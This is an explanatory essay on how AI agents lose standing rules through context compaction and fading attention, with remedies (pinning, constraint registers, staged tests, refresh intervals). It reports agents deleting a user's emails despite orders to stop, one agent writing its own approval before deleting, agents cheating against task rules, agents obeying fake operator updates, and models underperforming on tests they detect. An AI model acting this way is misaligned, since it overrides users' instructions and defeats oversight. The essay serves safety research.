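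Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Fortune (2026) quotes Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, telling an industry conference that the agent deleted the whole inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails.

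The cause isn't certain either. Yue told a commenter that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, which came after the compaction.

She had run the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. This was weak evidence that the rule would last, because a small inbox probably never triggered compaction.

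### Recreating the deletions

In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues recreated the situation with an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it an inbox of 460 emails and an instruction much like Yue's. When the context passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the harness compacted it with the summary prompt that OpenClaw uses. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going, but never approved a deletion.

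The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary omitted it (37%). When the scripted user restated the rule straight after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases such as "Keep going", so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 100 separate summaries.

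### Organisation-specific rules and safety norms

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested nine rules on seven models from different developers, in 1,323 simulated sessions. Each session had a long stretch of ordinary work followed by a request that would break the rule, and a program checked whether the agent's final tool call broke it. The models never broke the rule when it was fully visible in their context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions. They did the same thing in 47% of sessions when no rule had been stated, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rule's effect.

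The table shows how much compaction raised the rate of violations for each rule, averaged over the seven models.

| Rule | Increase in violations (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Send email only in English | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | 62 |
| Send status reports only through the approved channel | 43 |
| Spend no more than $100 without approval | 43 |
| Make database changes only in the approved region | 33 |
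| Don't delete production data | 14 |
| Don't read secret access keys | 10 |
| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | 0 |
| Don't turn off security logging | 0 |

The first five are organisation-specific rules that a model couldn't know unless told, and violations of these rose by 50 points on average. Violations of the other four rose by only 6 points. These are safety norms that models often follow without instructions because of their training, so a model can still follow them when the summary omits the written rule. A company that checks only for obviously dangerous actions would therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

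To confirm that the missing text was responsible, Chen gave one model, GLM-5.1, three versions of the same history. The model never broke the rules when it had the full 5,900-token version. It broke them 60% of the time when it had a summary that left the rules out, and never when the rules were added back to that summary.

### Who writes the summary

In some systems, one model writes the summary and another continues the task. Chen tested every combination of three models on the organisation-specific rules, with 15 sessions each. The table shows the percentage of sessions with a violation.

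| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Chen concludes that the failure comes from the summariser, not the acting model. GLM's results support this, since every agent did well with GLM's summaries, while GLM broke the rules in 53% of sessions when it worked from DeepSeek's. The acting model still matters once a summary has dropped a rule. With DeepSeek's summaries, violations ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted. A developer who tests an agent and later switches to a cheaper summariser therefore needs to test the agent again.

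The method of compaction also matters. Keeping only the most recent messages led to violations in 38% of sessions, the worst result of the four methods compared. The rate was 36% for summaries of summaries and 26% for ordinary summaries. A method that always kept the oldest message along with the newest ones had no violations, but the rule appears near the start of the sessions in this benchmark. It could lose a rule that a user adds halfway through. Yue asked her agent to check "this inbox too", which suggests that her instruction came partway through a longer exchange.

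These rates depend on how severely the harness compresses the context, and Chen deliberately used a tight limit. When the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

### Repeated compaction

A long task may go through many compactions, and each new summary starts from the previous one. If a rule has probability s of surviving each compaction, independently of the others, it has probability s^k of surviving k compactions. At 80% per compaction, 41% of rules would remain after four. Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

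Compacting a history while it is still short doesn't necessarily preserve more rules. In one set of tests by Wang and colleagues, up to about 90% of rules survived the compaction of a 10,000-token history, but only 36% survived at 100,000 tokens with the best open-weight summariser. Compacting every 10,000 tokens instead would mean ten compactions over 100,000 tokens, and if each kept 90% of the remaining rules, 0.9^10, or 35%, would survive, which is almost the same.

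Salle and colleagues counted the rules missing from summaries in longer, more realistic work. Their agents had to rebuild existing software tools from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The average number of rules left out per summary was 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

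This is slower than the simple formula predicts. If each compaction removed 31% of the remaining rules, about 2.9 of the three would be gone by the tenth. The difference may come from averaging across models, since a model that keeps nearly all its rules lowers the average loss.

Agents in these tests started cheating before the first compaction, so missing rules did not explain why they started. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it, so the violation could cause the omission. Their results are good evidence that rules disappear, but not that losing them leads to harm. The evidence of harm comes from the simulated inbox and from the requests in Chen's tests.

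### Which rules survive a summary

Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different rules into long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks, and checked whether each rule was still in the compacted text. On average, only 17% of the rules remained, but the results varied widely. Keeping the five latest turns preserved almost none of them. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in the research tasks but only 7% in the chats.

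The position of the rule had a large effect. The table shows the percentage of rules that gpt-oss-120b kept in the tool-using sessions.

| Where the user stated the rule | 50,000-token history | 100,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 59 | 36 |
| Middle message | 70 | 57 |
| Last message | 81 | 80 |

Repeating a rule helped, but most of the gain came from the first ten repetitions and almost none came after about 30. Firmer wording also helped a little. With another summary prompt, the model kept 9% of rules stated plainly, 22% of those introduced as an important constraint, and 24% of those also said to apply for the rest of the session. Overall, the model kept rules about how to work, such as "always search before answering", least often.

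Rules from real projects survived slightly more often. Of 126 constraints that people had written in software issues, the best summariser kept 29%. Even the five latest turns contained 17.5% of them, because the agent sometimes repeated a constraint as it worked. Repeating an instruction brings it back inside the window, just as a confirming observation renews the evidence for a value estimate, but a rule about a situation that never comes up doesn't get repeated.

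Rules survived much more often in the 44 real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, where summaries kept 81% of 269 user constraints. This figure is not directly comparable with the one from the controlled tests, where the inserted rules had little to do with the surrounding text and many of the summarisers were small open-weight models. More than a third of the constraints in the coding sessions described features to build, which a summary of the work would naturally include. Only 6% of these disappeared, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. The agent can often recover a missing feature request from the files it has written, but an instruction not to touch something usually leaves no trace in them. Most benchmarks score the finished work, so they wouldn't measure this loss.

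### Fading while the rule is still in view

A model can also start to follow a rule less often before any compaction. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules in a simulated debugging session and kept the rules in the context throughout. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less as the context grows but keep following requirements, and attributes the decline to the model paying less attention to a distant rule.

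The results for individual rules are less consistent. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%, but it obeyed a ban on the word "however" at least 90% of the time at every depth. Qwen 3.5 ended fewer than half of its replies with a required phrase. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no bans or requirements. The bans that models obeyed less at greater depth were on things they habitually use in a long technical report, so the strength of the habit may matter more than whether the rule is a ban.

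Requirements may also last because the agent reinforces them by following them. Each reply that includes the incident number gives the model another example to copy, while a reply without bullet points contains no reminder of the ban on them. Gamage accepts that the experiment can't separate this explanation from fading attention. The experiment also tested only formatting rules, so the rates may not apply to a ban on revealing passwords.

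The proposed remedy is to restate the rules before compliance falls to 50%, which happened after about 11 turns in Mistral and 7 in Qwen. None of the experiment's three arms tested this remedy. The threshold is also far too low for a safety rule, because an operator who followed the advice could let compliance drop almost to 50% before each reminder.

Compacting the history and restating the rule after the summary can work better than keeping the full history. In Wang and colleagues' tool-using sessions, the model chose a compliant response over a non-compliant one 46% of the time without a rule. It did so only 65% of the time with the rule at the top of an uncompacted 100,000-token history, and about 98% of the time with the rule placed after a short summary.

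### Pinning

*Pinning* means keeping a rule outside the material that compaction may shorten and restoring it word for word afterwards. In the version Chen tested, the harness stores the rules in a separate buffer, puts them back after every compaction and checks that the new context contains them.

Pinning the rule brought violations back to 0% in all seven models. In a larger run with five models, the rate was also 0%, with an upper confidence limit of 1.4%. The pinned text was about 47 tokens long, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning didn't make the agents too cautious either. When Chen gave three models requests that the rules allowed, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase under the limit, they completed 99% of them, compared with 90% when the rule was in an ordinary uncompacted context.

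Putting the rule in the system message, a block of instructions that many harnesses never compact, worked equally well. But users don't always control the system message, and rules often come from elsewhere. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when a rule came as a user's standing instruction, 45 when it came from stored memory, and 33 when it came from a tool, such as a program that opens a policy document.

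OpenClaw now has a form of pinning. A code change titled *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable (#34556)* lets an operator choose which sections of a standing instruction file the program restores after compaction. The example in the documentation includes a section called "Red Lines", and an empty list turns the feature off. The feature protects rules in that file but not an instruction typed into the chat, as Yue's was. After the incident, her agent told her it had saved the rule to memory, according to Windows Central. That will help only if the program puts the saved rule back in the context whenever the agent needs it.

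### A separate register of constraints

Before the harness can pin a rule, something has to identify it. Wang and colleagues use a small language model that reads each user message as it arrives. If the message contains a lasting rule, the model adds the rule to a register, which the harness attaches to every summary.

The register held 90% to 95% of the inserted rules, depending on the kind of session. Compliance rose from about 54% with the summary alone to between 93% and 96% with the register. Asking the summariser to preserve constraints was much less effective. In the chats, this raised retention from 1% to 25% for one summariser and from 3% to 38% for another, compared with 90% for the register. A likely reason is that the small model judges each message when it is new and short, while the summariser has to find one sentence in 100,000 tokens.

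The register was least reliable for rules about actions, such as not sending email without approval, which are often the most important rules to keep. It caught 88% of them. It also reads only user messages, so it would miss a policy that the agent opened as a file.

Another problem is that the small model is instructed to save a rule only if the rule would clearly still apply to an unrelated question several turns later, and to discard doubtful cases. Yue's instruction concerned one inbox and one task, so the model might reasonably have discarded it. The inbox experiment did not include the register, so it doesn't show whether this would happen. For actions that can't be undone, saving doubtful cases would be safer, because a needless question does much less harm than a deleted inbox.

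### Implicit rules and rules the agent ignores

Neither method works for a rule that nobody has stated. A user who removes client names from three drafts in a row shows the agent what to do but leaves no sentence to pin. Chen excludes such cases from the method. A harness could make the rule explicit by having a model guess it and asking the user to confirm the wording, but the user would then have to review every rule the model proposed.

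Keeping a rule in view doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In one of the 13 inbox sessions that went wrong after the scripted user restated the rule, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, the agent asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step, and it eventually deleted eight emails. Such failures can add up over a long session even if they are rare at any one step. An agent with a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule at each step would break it in 13% of 140-step sessions.

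The type of rule may matter too. Chen tested fixed limits and single requests, and agents broke pinned rules only in some of the sessions where a message claimed to cancel them. A rule such as "Don't act until I tell you to" requires the agent to judge whether approval has arrived, and a message such as "keep going" is easy to misread as approval.

If an action is irreversible, a check inside the tool is more reliable than text in the context. The deletion tool in the inbox experiment had no built-in approval step. If it had required confirmation from the user's own screen, no summary could have removed that requirement. The Blocker in *Trial without Error* worked the same way, stopping forbidden moves whatever the agent had learned.

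### Revoking a pinned rule

A pinned rule never disappears by accident, so it stays in force even after it becomes obsolete. If a company forbids its agent to email anyone outside the company and then hires an outside law firm, the ban also stops the agent from emailing the lawyers. Someone has to be able to lift or change the ban, but the agent must accept the change only from people authorized to make it.

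Chen found that text in the conversation is a poor way to change a pinned rule. When a recent message claimed to be a policy update from the operator, agents broke the rule in 17% of sessions. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rule reduced this to 10%. The model receives the operator's words and everyone else's in the same stream of text, so it can't reliably tell who wrote them. Chen concludes that changes need a trusted channel outside that stream. For example, the operator could log in to a settings page and edit the pinned text. A message in the conversation could then lead the agent to request a change, but couldn't change the rule itself.

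Wang and colleagues define a constraint as lasting until someone revises or revokes it or its scope ends, but their register only adds new rules and skips duplicates. Suppose Yue had told the agent to delete all newsletters from now on without asking. The register would probably have gained a second rule that contradicted the first, with nothing to show which was current. A one-off approval could be lost while the old rule remained. If she had approved a list of forty deletions in an ordinary message, the next summary could have omitted it, while the register restored the instruction to wait. The agent would have to ask her again, which is annoying but safe.

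To avoid this, each entry in the register could record who set the rule, what it covers and what would end it, and an authorised change could replace the old entry. Without a way to remove rules, the register would also keep growing. At 47 tokens each, 200 rules would use 9,400 tokens, about as much as the whole history that some harnesses compact. Chen found no violations when the relevant rule was pinned with 15 others, but did not test hundreds.

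Automatic expiry dates would keep the register short, but the agent would again forget rules because of their age. A date could instead prompt the agent to ask whether the rule still applies. The robot at the gate had no easy way to find out whether the danger was still there, but an agent can often find out with a single message. It has to ask someone with authority over the rule, who may not be the person in the conversation.

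## Testing seldom-used values and refreshing them in time

Pinning keeps a rule's text in place and replay keeps training a network on old cases, but neither shows whether the learner still follows the rule. Ordinary performance figures rarely show it either. In version B of the gate example, one harmful entry every 6,600 steps, with a penalty of 100 each time, lowers the robot's average reward by only about 0.015 per step. If the reward from ordinary work has a standard deviation of 5, an operator comparing average rewards would need about 900,000 steps from before the robot lost the rule, and as many from after, to tell the drop from chance. By then the robot would have made about 135 harmful entries.

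### What task scores leave out

Language-model agents can likewise lose a rule without their scores showing it. Salle and colleagues varied the threshold at which the harness compacted an agent's context. GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two at the highest, yet its task scores hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores also hardly changed, though GPT-5.3-Codex lost points on one benchmark. Meanwhile, the summaries were dropping the rules against cheating.

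They then rescored the runs on two benchmarks, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. Under the ordinary score, runs with many compactions did about as well as runs with none. Under the stricter score, runs without compaction scored 0.03 below the average for their task, and runs with 32 or more compactions scored 0.28 below. Runs with more compactions were also longer, which gave the agents more time to break a rule, and few runs in each group broke one.

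In one study of real coding sessions, summaries dropped 19% of the 269 user constraints, or 24.5% according to a second judge model. The evidence that dropping a constraint leads to a violation is weaker. Among constraints that came up again, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped ones (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%), a difference that could easily be chance. Half of the dropped constraints never came up again.

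In the tests where agents rebuilt software, they broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases when the summary had dropped it and 0.3% when the summary had kept it, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for nearly all the cheating that began before any compaction. Its cheating began that early in 10 of its 12 runs with a violation, compared with 1 of 21 for the two GPT models. Most of the GPT violations came after a summary that had dropped the rule, but the GPT models' summaries dropped most rules nearly every time, so the timing is weak evidence that dropping a rule led to the violation.

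### Staging the rare situation

Waiting for rare situations to arise produces too little evidence, so a tester has to create them. The tester first lists them from written rules, incident reports and maintenance records. The list will probably be incomplete. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a partial check. The tester draws inputs at random and keeps updating an upper limit on the chance that the next one will reveal a new failure. Testing can stop once the limit falls below a chosen threshold. At the gate, alarms occur at only one step in 2,000, so a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would be too high because testing could stop before the robot had encountered any alarm.

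For each situation on the list, the tester copies the learner and switches off learning in the copy, so that the test neither refreshes nor damages the value. The tester then disarms the machine behind the gate, sounds the alarm and records what the robot tries to do.

A robot that always picks the higher estimate will pass this test until its choice reverses. The decay shows earlier in the estimate itself. With a decay rate of 0.001, the estimate rises from −100 to −10 in about 2,300 steps, half the time the reversal takes. For a learner that samples its actions from learned probabilities, the equivalent measure is the probability of the forbidden action.

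A tester who can't read the robot's estimates can expose the loss with a harder version of the situation. Suppose a delivery is urgent, so waiting has a value of −10 instead of −1, and the robot knows this. A robot whose estimate for entering has faded to −9 will still wait at an ordinary alarm, but it will enter when the delivery is urgent. A robot that still has the full −100 will wait in both cases.

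### Forgotten or never learned

A robot that enters during a staged alarm may have lost the constraint, or it may never have learned it. To tell these apart, the tester puts four versions of the learner through the same situations:

- a frozen copy, saved when the constraint was last known to work
- the learner as it is today
- a version without the rule
- today's learner with the rule restored

A tester can remove or restore a language-model agent's rule by editing its context, as Chen did in the compaction experiments. For the robot, the tester can set the estimate for entering to 0 to remove the rule, or back to −100 to restore it. For a neural network, the tester has to train a separate version without the relevant examples. The table uses invented rates of forbidden actions to show how to read the results.

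| Frozen copy | Today's learner | Without the rule | Rule restored | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% | The learner has forgotten the rule |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 0% | It never learned the rule properly |
| 0% | 40% | 60% | 40% | It no longer recognises the situation, or no longer acts on the rule |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | The test doesn't depend on the rule |

A reader could easily mistake the last row for success. The frozen copy also provides a check on the test. It can't forget, so if its results change from one month to the next, the test must have changed.

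To test whether further training is causing the loss, one can copy the learner, set the copy's learning rate to zero, and compare the two as they continue from the same point, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong.

### Testing during learning

Coursey and colleagues define safe continual reinforcement learning to include retention. After every change, the agent's expected safety cost must stay within the limit for the current task and every earlier one, from every starting state. An average over ordinary episodes can't verify this for the gate, because few ordinary episodes start near an alarm.

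A test at the end of training can also miss a temporary loss. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) trained an image classifier on 20 tasks in sequence, replaying stored examples, and tested it at intervals as short as one update. Accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply when a new task began and then partly recovered, a pattern they call the *stability gap*. At the end of training, accuracy averaged 32.9% over all the tasks. The table shows the lowest accuracy measured on each earlier task after the classifier had learned it, averaged over those tasks.

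| Updates between tests | Average lowest accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.6% |

Testing every 1,000 updates still revealed most of the drop, so someone who can't test constantly can learn a lot from occasional tests. The drop was larger when consecutive tasks were less alike, which suggests testing most often just after a major change.

More replay doesn't necessarily prevent these lapses. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports them, under the name "stability gap", in preliminary experiments even when the network trained on all its old data together with the new. It is safer to leave a tested copy in control while another copy trains, and to replace it only after the new copy passes the staged tests.

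### A general measure of forgetting

Sanati and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on task performance. They ask what happens when a learner trains on outcomes drawn from its own predictions. Such outcomes contain nothing new to the learner, so on average its predictions shouldn't change. If they do, the update rule is losing information. Their *propensity to forget* is

Γₖ(t) = D(current predictions ‖ average predictions after k such updates)

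where D measures the difference between two probability distributions, for example by KL divergence. To estimate it, a program clones the learner many times, trains each clone for k updates on outcomes it has generated itself, and averages the clones' predictions.

This separates forgetting from justified changes of mind. In one thought experiment, a clock changes its state at every tick but doesn't forget, because its predictions about later times remain consistent. Similarly, a robot that lowers its estimate of a danger exactly in line with a known hazard rate would not be forgetting. The paper also proves that exact Bayesian updating has a propensity to forget of zero.

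In the gate example, the result depends heavily on the settings. Several of their experiments used up to 40 updates. With a decay rate of 0.001, 40 updates would move the estimate for entering only from −100 to −96, so the robot would make the same choice before and after. Testing whether that choice survives a long quiet period requires k in the thousands, and every clone has to run for that long.

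The procedure takes its inputs from a validation set, which is data held back from training. If alarms make up one input in 2,000, even a complete reversal at alarms would hardly affect the average, so the tester has to add staged alarms and report their result separately.

A low score doesn't show that a value is correct, because a learner that never updates scores zero even if its values are wrong. The measure is useful for comparing update rules, but it can't replace the staged tests.

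### How many clean trials are enough

If the robot enters at a fraction p of staged alarms, the chance that n independent trials show no entry is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

n ≈ 3/p

If n trials produce no violation, the violation rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The table compares staged alarms with waiting for natural ones, which occur once in 2,000 steps.

| Rate to rule out | Staged alarms without a violation | Steps of waiting for natural alarms |
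|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 million |

A single violation raises the number of trials needed for the same bound to about 4.7/p. The tester has to count that violation and can't keep restarting the test until a run has none.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same rule for medical trials and warns that detecting no events doesn't prove a treatment harmless. It advises asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. Time is especially important for forgetting, because three thousand staged alarms straight after a confirmation show only that the robot knows the rule at that point. To test retention, the alarms have to come at the end of a quiet period as long as any the robot will face in use.

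The trials also have to be independent. If the robot's choice is fully determined by its inputs, repeating an identical alarm 3,000 times provides no more evidence than sounding it once. The tester needs to vary the lighting, the load and the direction of approach.

A small test that finds no failures is weak evidence that rare failures are absent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. If the true rate of harm is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and both seem equally likely beforehand, this result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. Each trial is far more informative when safe and unsafe models respond very differently. If a procedure produces harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one harmless result is as informative as harmless answers to about 4,400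 of the ordinary prompts. The urgent delivery at the gate is a test of this kind.

A second safeguard doesn't automatically reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the robot and a separate lock on the gate each pass 300 tests, which puts each failure rate below about 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, multiplying these rates suggests that both would fail together less than once in 10,000 alarms. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a more cautious bound that doesn't assume independence. It adds the tests together, giving 3/600, or 1 in 200. This caution may be necessary because a faulty alarm sensor that feeds both safeguards could make them fail together.

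### Setting a refresh interval

Once the operator knows how fast a value fades, they need to refresh it before the choice reverses. For value decay, they can find the longest safe interval by putting the weakest estimate they will accept into the reversal-time formula in place of the value of waiting. With a decay rate of 0.001 and a baseline of 0, refreshing every 2,300 steps keeps the estimate for entering at −10 or lower, at least ten times as bad as waiting. In version A, a natural alarm also restarts the timer, but about a third of the gaps between alarms are longer than 2,300 steps.

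If one refresh is missed on this schedule, the estimate reaches −1 after two intervals, or 4,600 steps, and the choice is about to reverse. To keep the estimate at −10 even when one refresh fails, the operator has to halve the interval to 1,150 steps.

The calculation also assumes that each refresh restores the full −100. With a step size of 0.1, a single refresh closes only a tenth of the gap, so on the 2,300-step schedule the estimate would eventually shrink to about −1.1 before each refresh, leaving almost no margin. A burst of 22 refreshes every 2,300 steps would keep the estimate at about −9 or lower. Alternatively, single refreshes every 640 steps would keep it at −10 or lower with less than a fifth as many refreshes, because the later refreshes in a burst act on a gap that the earlier ones have already narrowed.

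For a sliding window, the interval between refreshes must be shorter than the window. There is no such formula for neural networks, so the operator has to measure how long the constraint survives in copies trained on different sequences of new work. The shortest survival time is a better guide than the average, and refreshing at half the shortest time leaves some margin. Language-model agents need their rules restored at every compaction, however many steps have passed since the last one.

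### Drills, simulations and labelled examples

A drill tests the whole system, including the alarm sensor, by using the real gate with the machine disarmed. But if the robot enters and nothing happens, it learns that entering during an alarm is safe. In version B, a robot that waits learns nothing about entering. A drill therefore refreshes the value only if a supervisor or a program supplies the penalty that the disarmed machine doesn't.

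Simulated experience avoids the lost working time and can cover conditions that are hard to arrange in a warehouse. The simulated alarm has to look enough like the real one for the penalty to carry over.

Refreshing values with labelled examples usually takes the fewest resources. The examples can be stored alarms marked with the penalty for entering, or harmful requests paired with refusals. A few hundred of these refusals prevented most of the loss in the fine-tuning experiments by Pham and colleagues. When Sanati and colleagues varied how many examples a replay buffer could store, an intermediate size worked best. Small buffers caused high, unstable forgetting, while very large ones brought back outdated experience and made learning less efficient.

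For most constraints, it makes sense to refresh often from examples or simulation and run occasional drills to check that the lesson works on real equipment. The tester should keep the test cases out of the refresh data. Otherwise, the learner may pass only by having memorised them.

### Recognised tests and obsolete rules

Staged situations can differ from real ones in ways that matter. If a supervisor stands beside the gate during every drill, the robot may learn to wait only when it sees a supervisor. It would then have a perfect record in drills, and more of the same drills wouldn't reveal the problem. Kaur makes a similar point about language models, which can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If a model switches to one fixed strategy whenever it recognises a test, thousands more trials mostly provide information about that strategy.

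An operator can compare the robot's estimates at staged alarms with those it recorded at natural ones. A large difference means that the robot treats them as different situations. For a language model, testers can build cases from real deployment records, although a model that behaves well on these may still have detected something artificial about them.

Refreshing also preserves an obsolete rule as well as it preserves a valid one. Suppose the danger at the gate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending at each step, and the robot gets a full refresh every 2,300 steps. After ten refreshes, the estimate has never risen above −10, but without outside evidence there is only a 10% chance that the danger remains. The refreshes came from the operator's records, so they are not evidence of the gate's current state.

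Before each refresh, the operator should therefore check that the rule still holds, using a maintenance record, a safe probe or a question to the person responsible. If the check shows that the danger has gone, the operator should remove the rule's stored examples along with the rule, or the next round of replay will teach it again. If the check is inconclusive and the harm would be severe, the operator can refresh the rule but should mark it as unconfirmed. The record for each rule should list the dates of its last refresh and its last confirmation separately, because a recent refresh can make an old rule look well supported.
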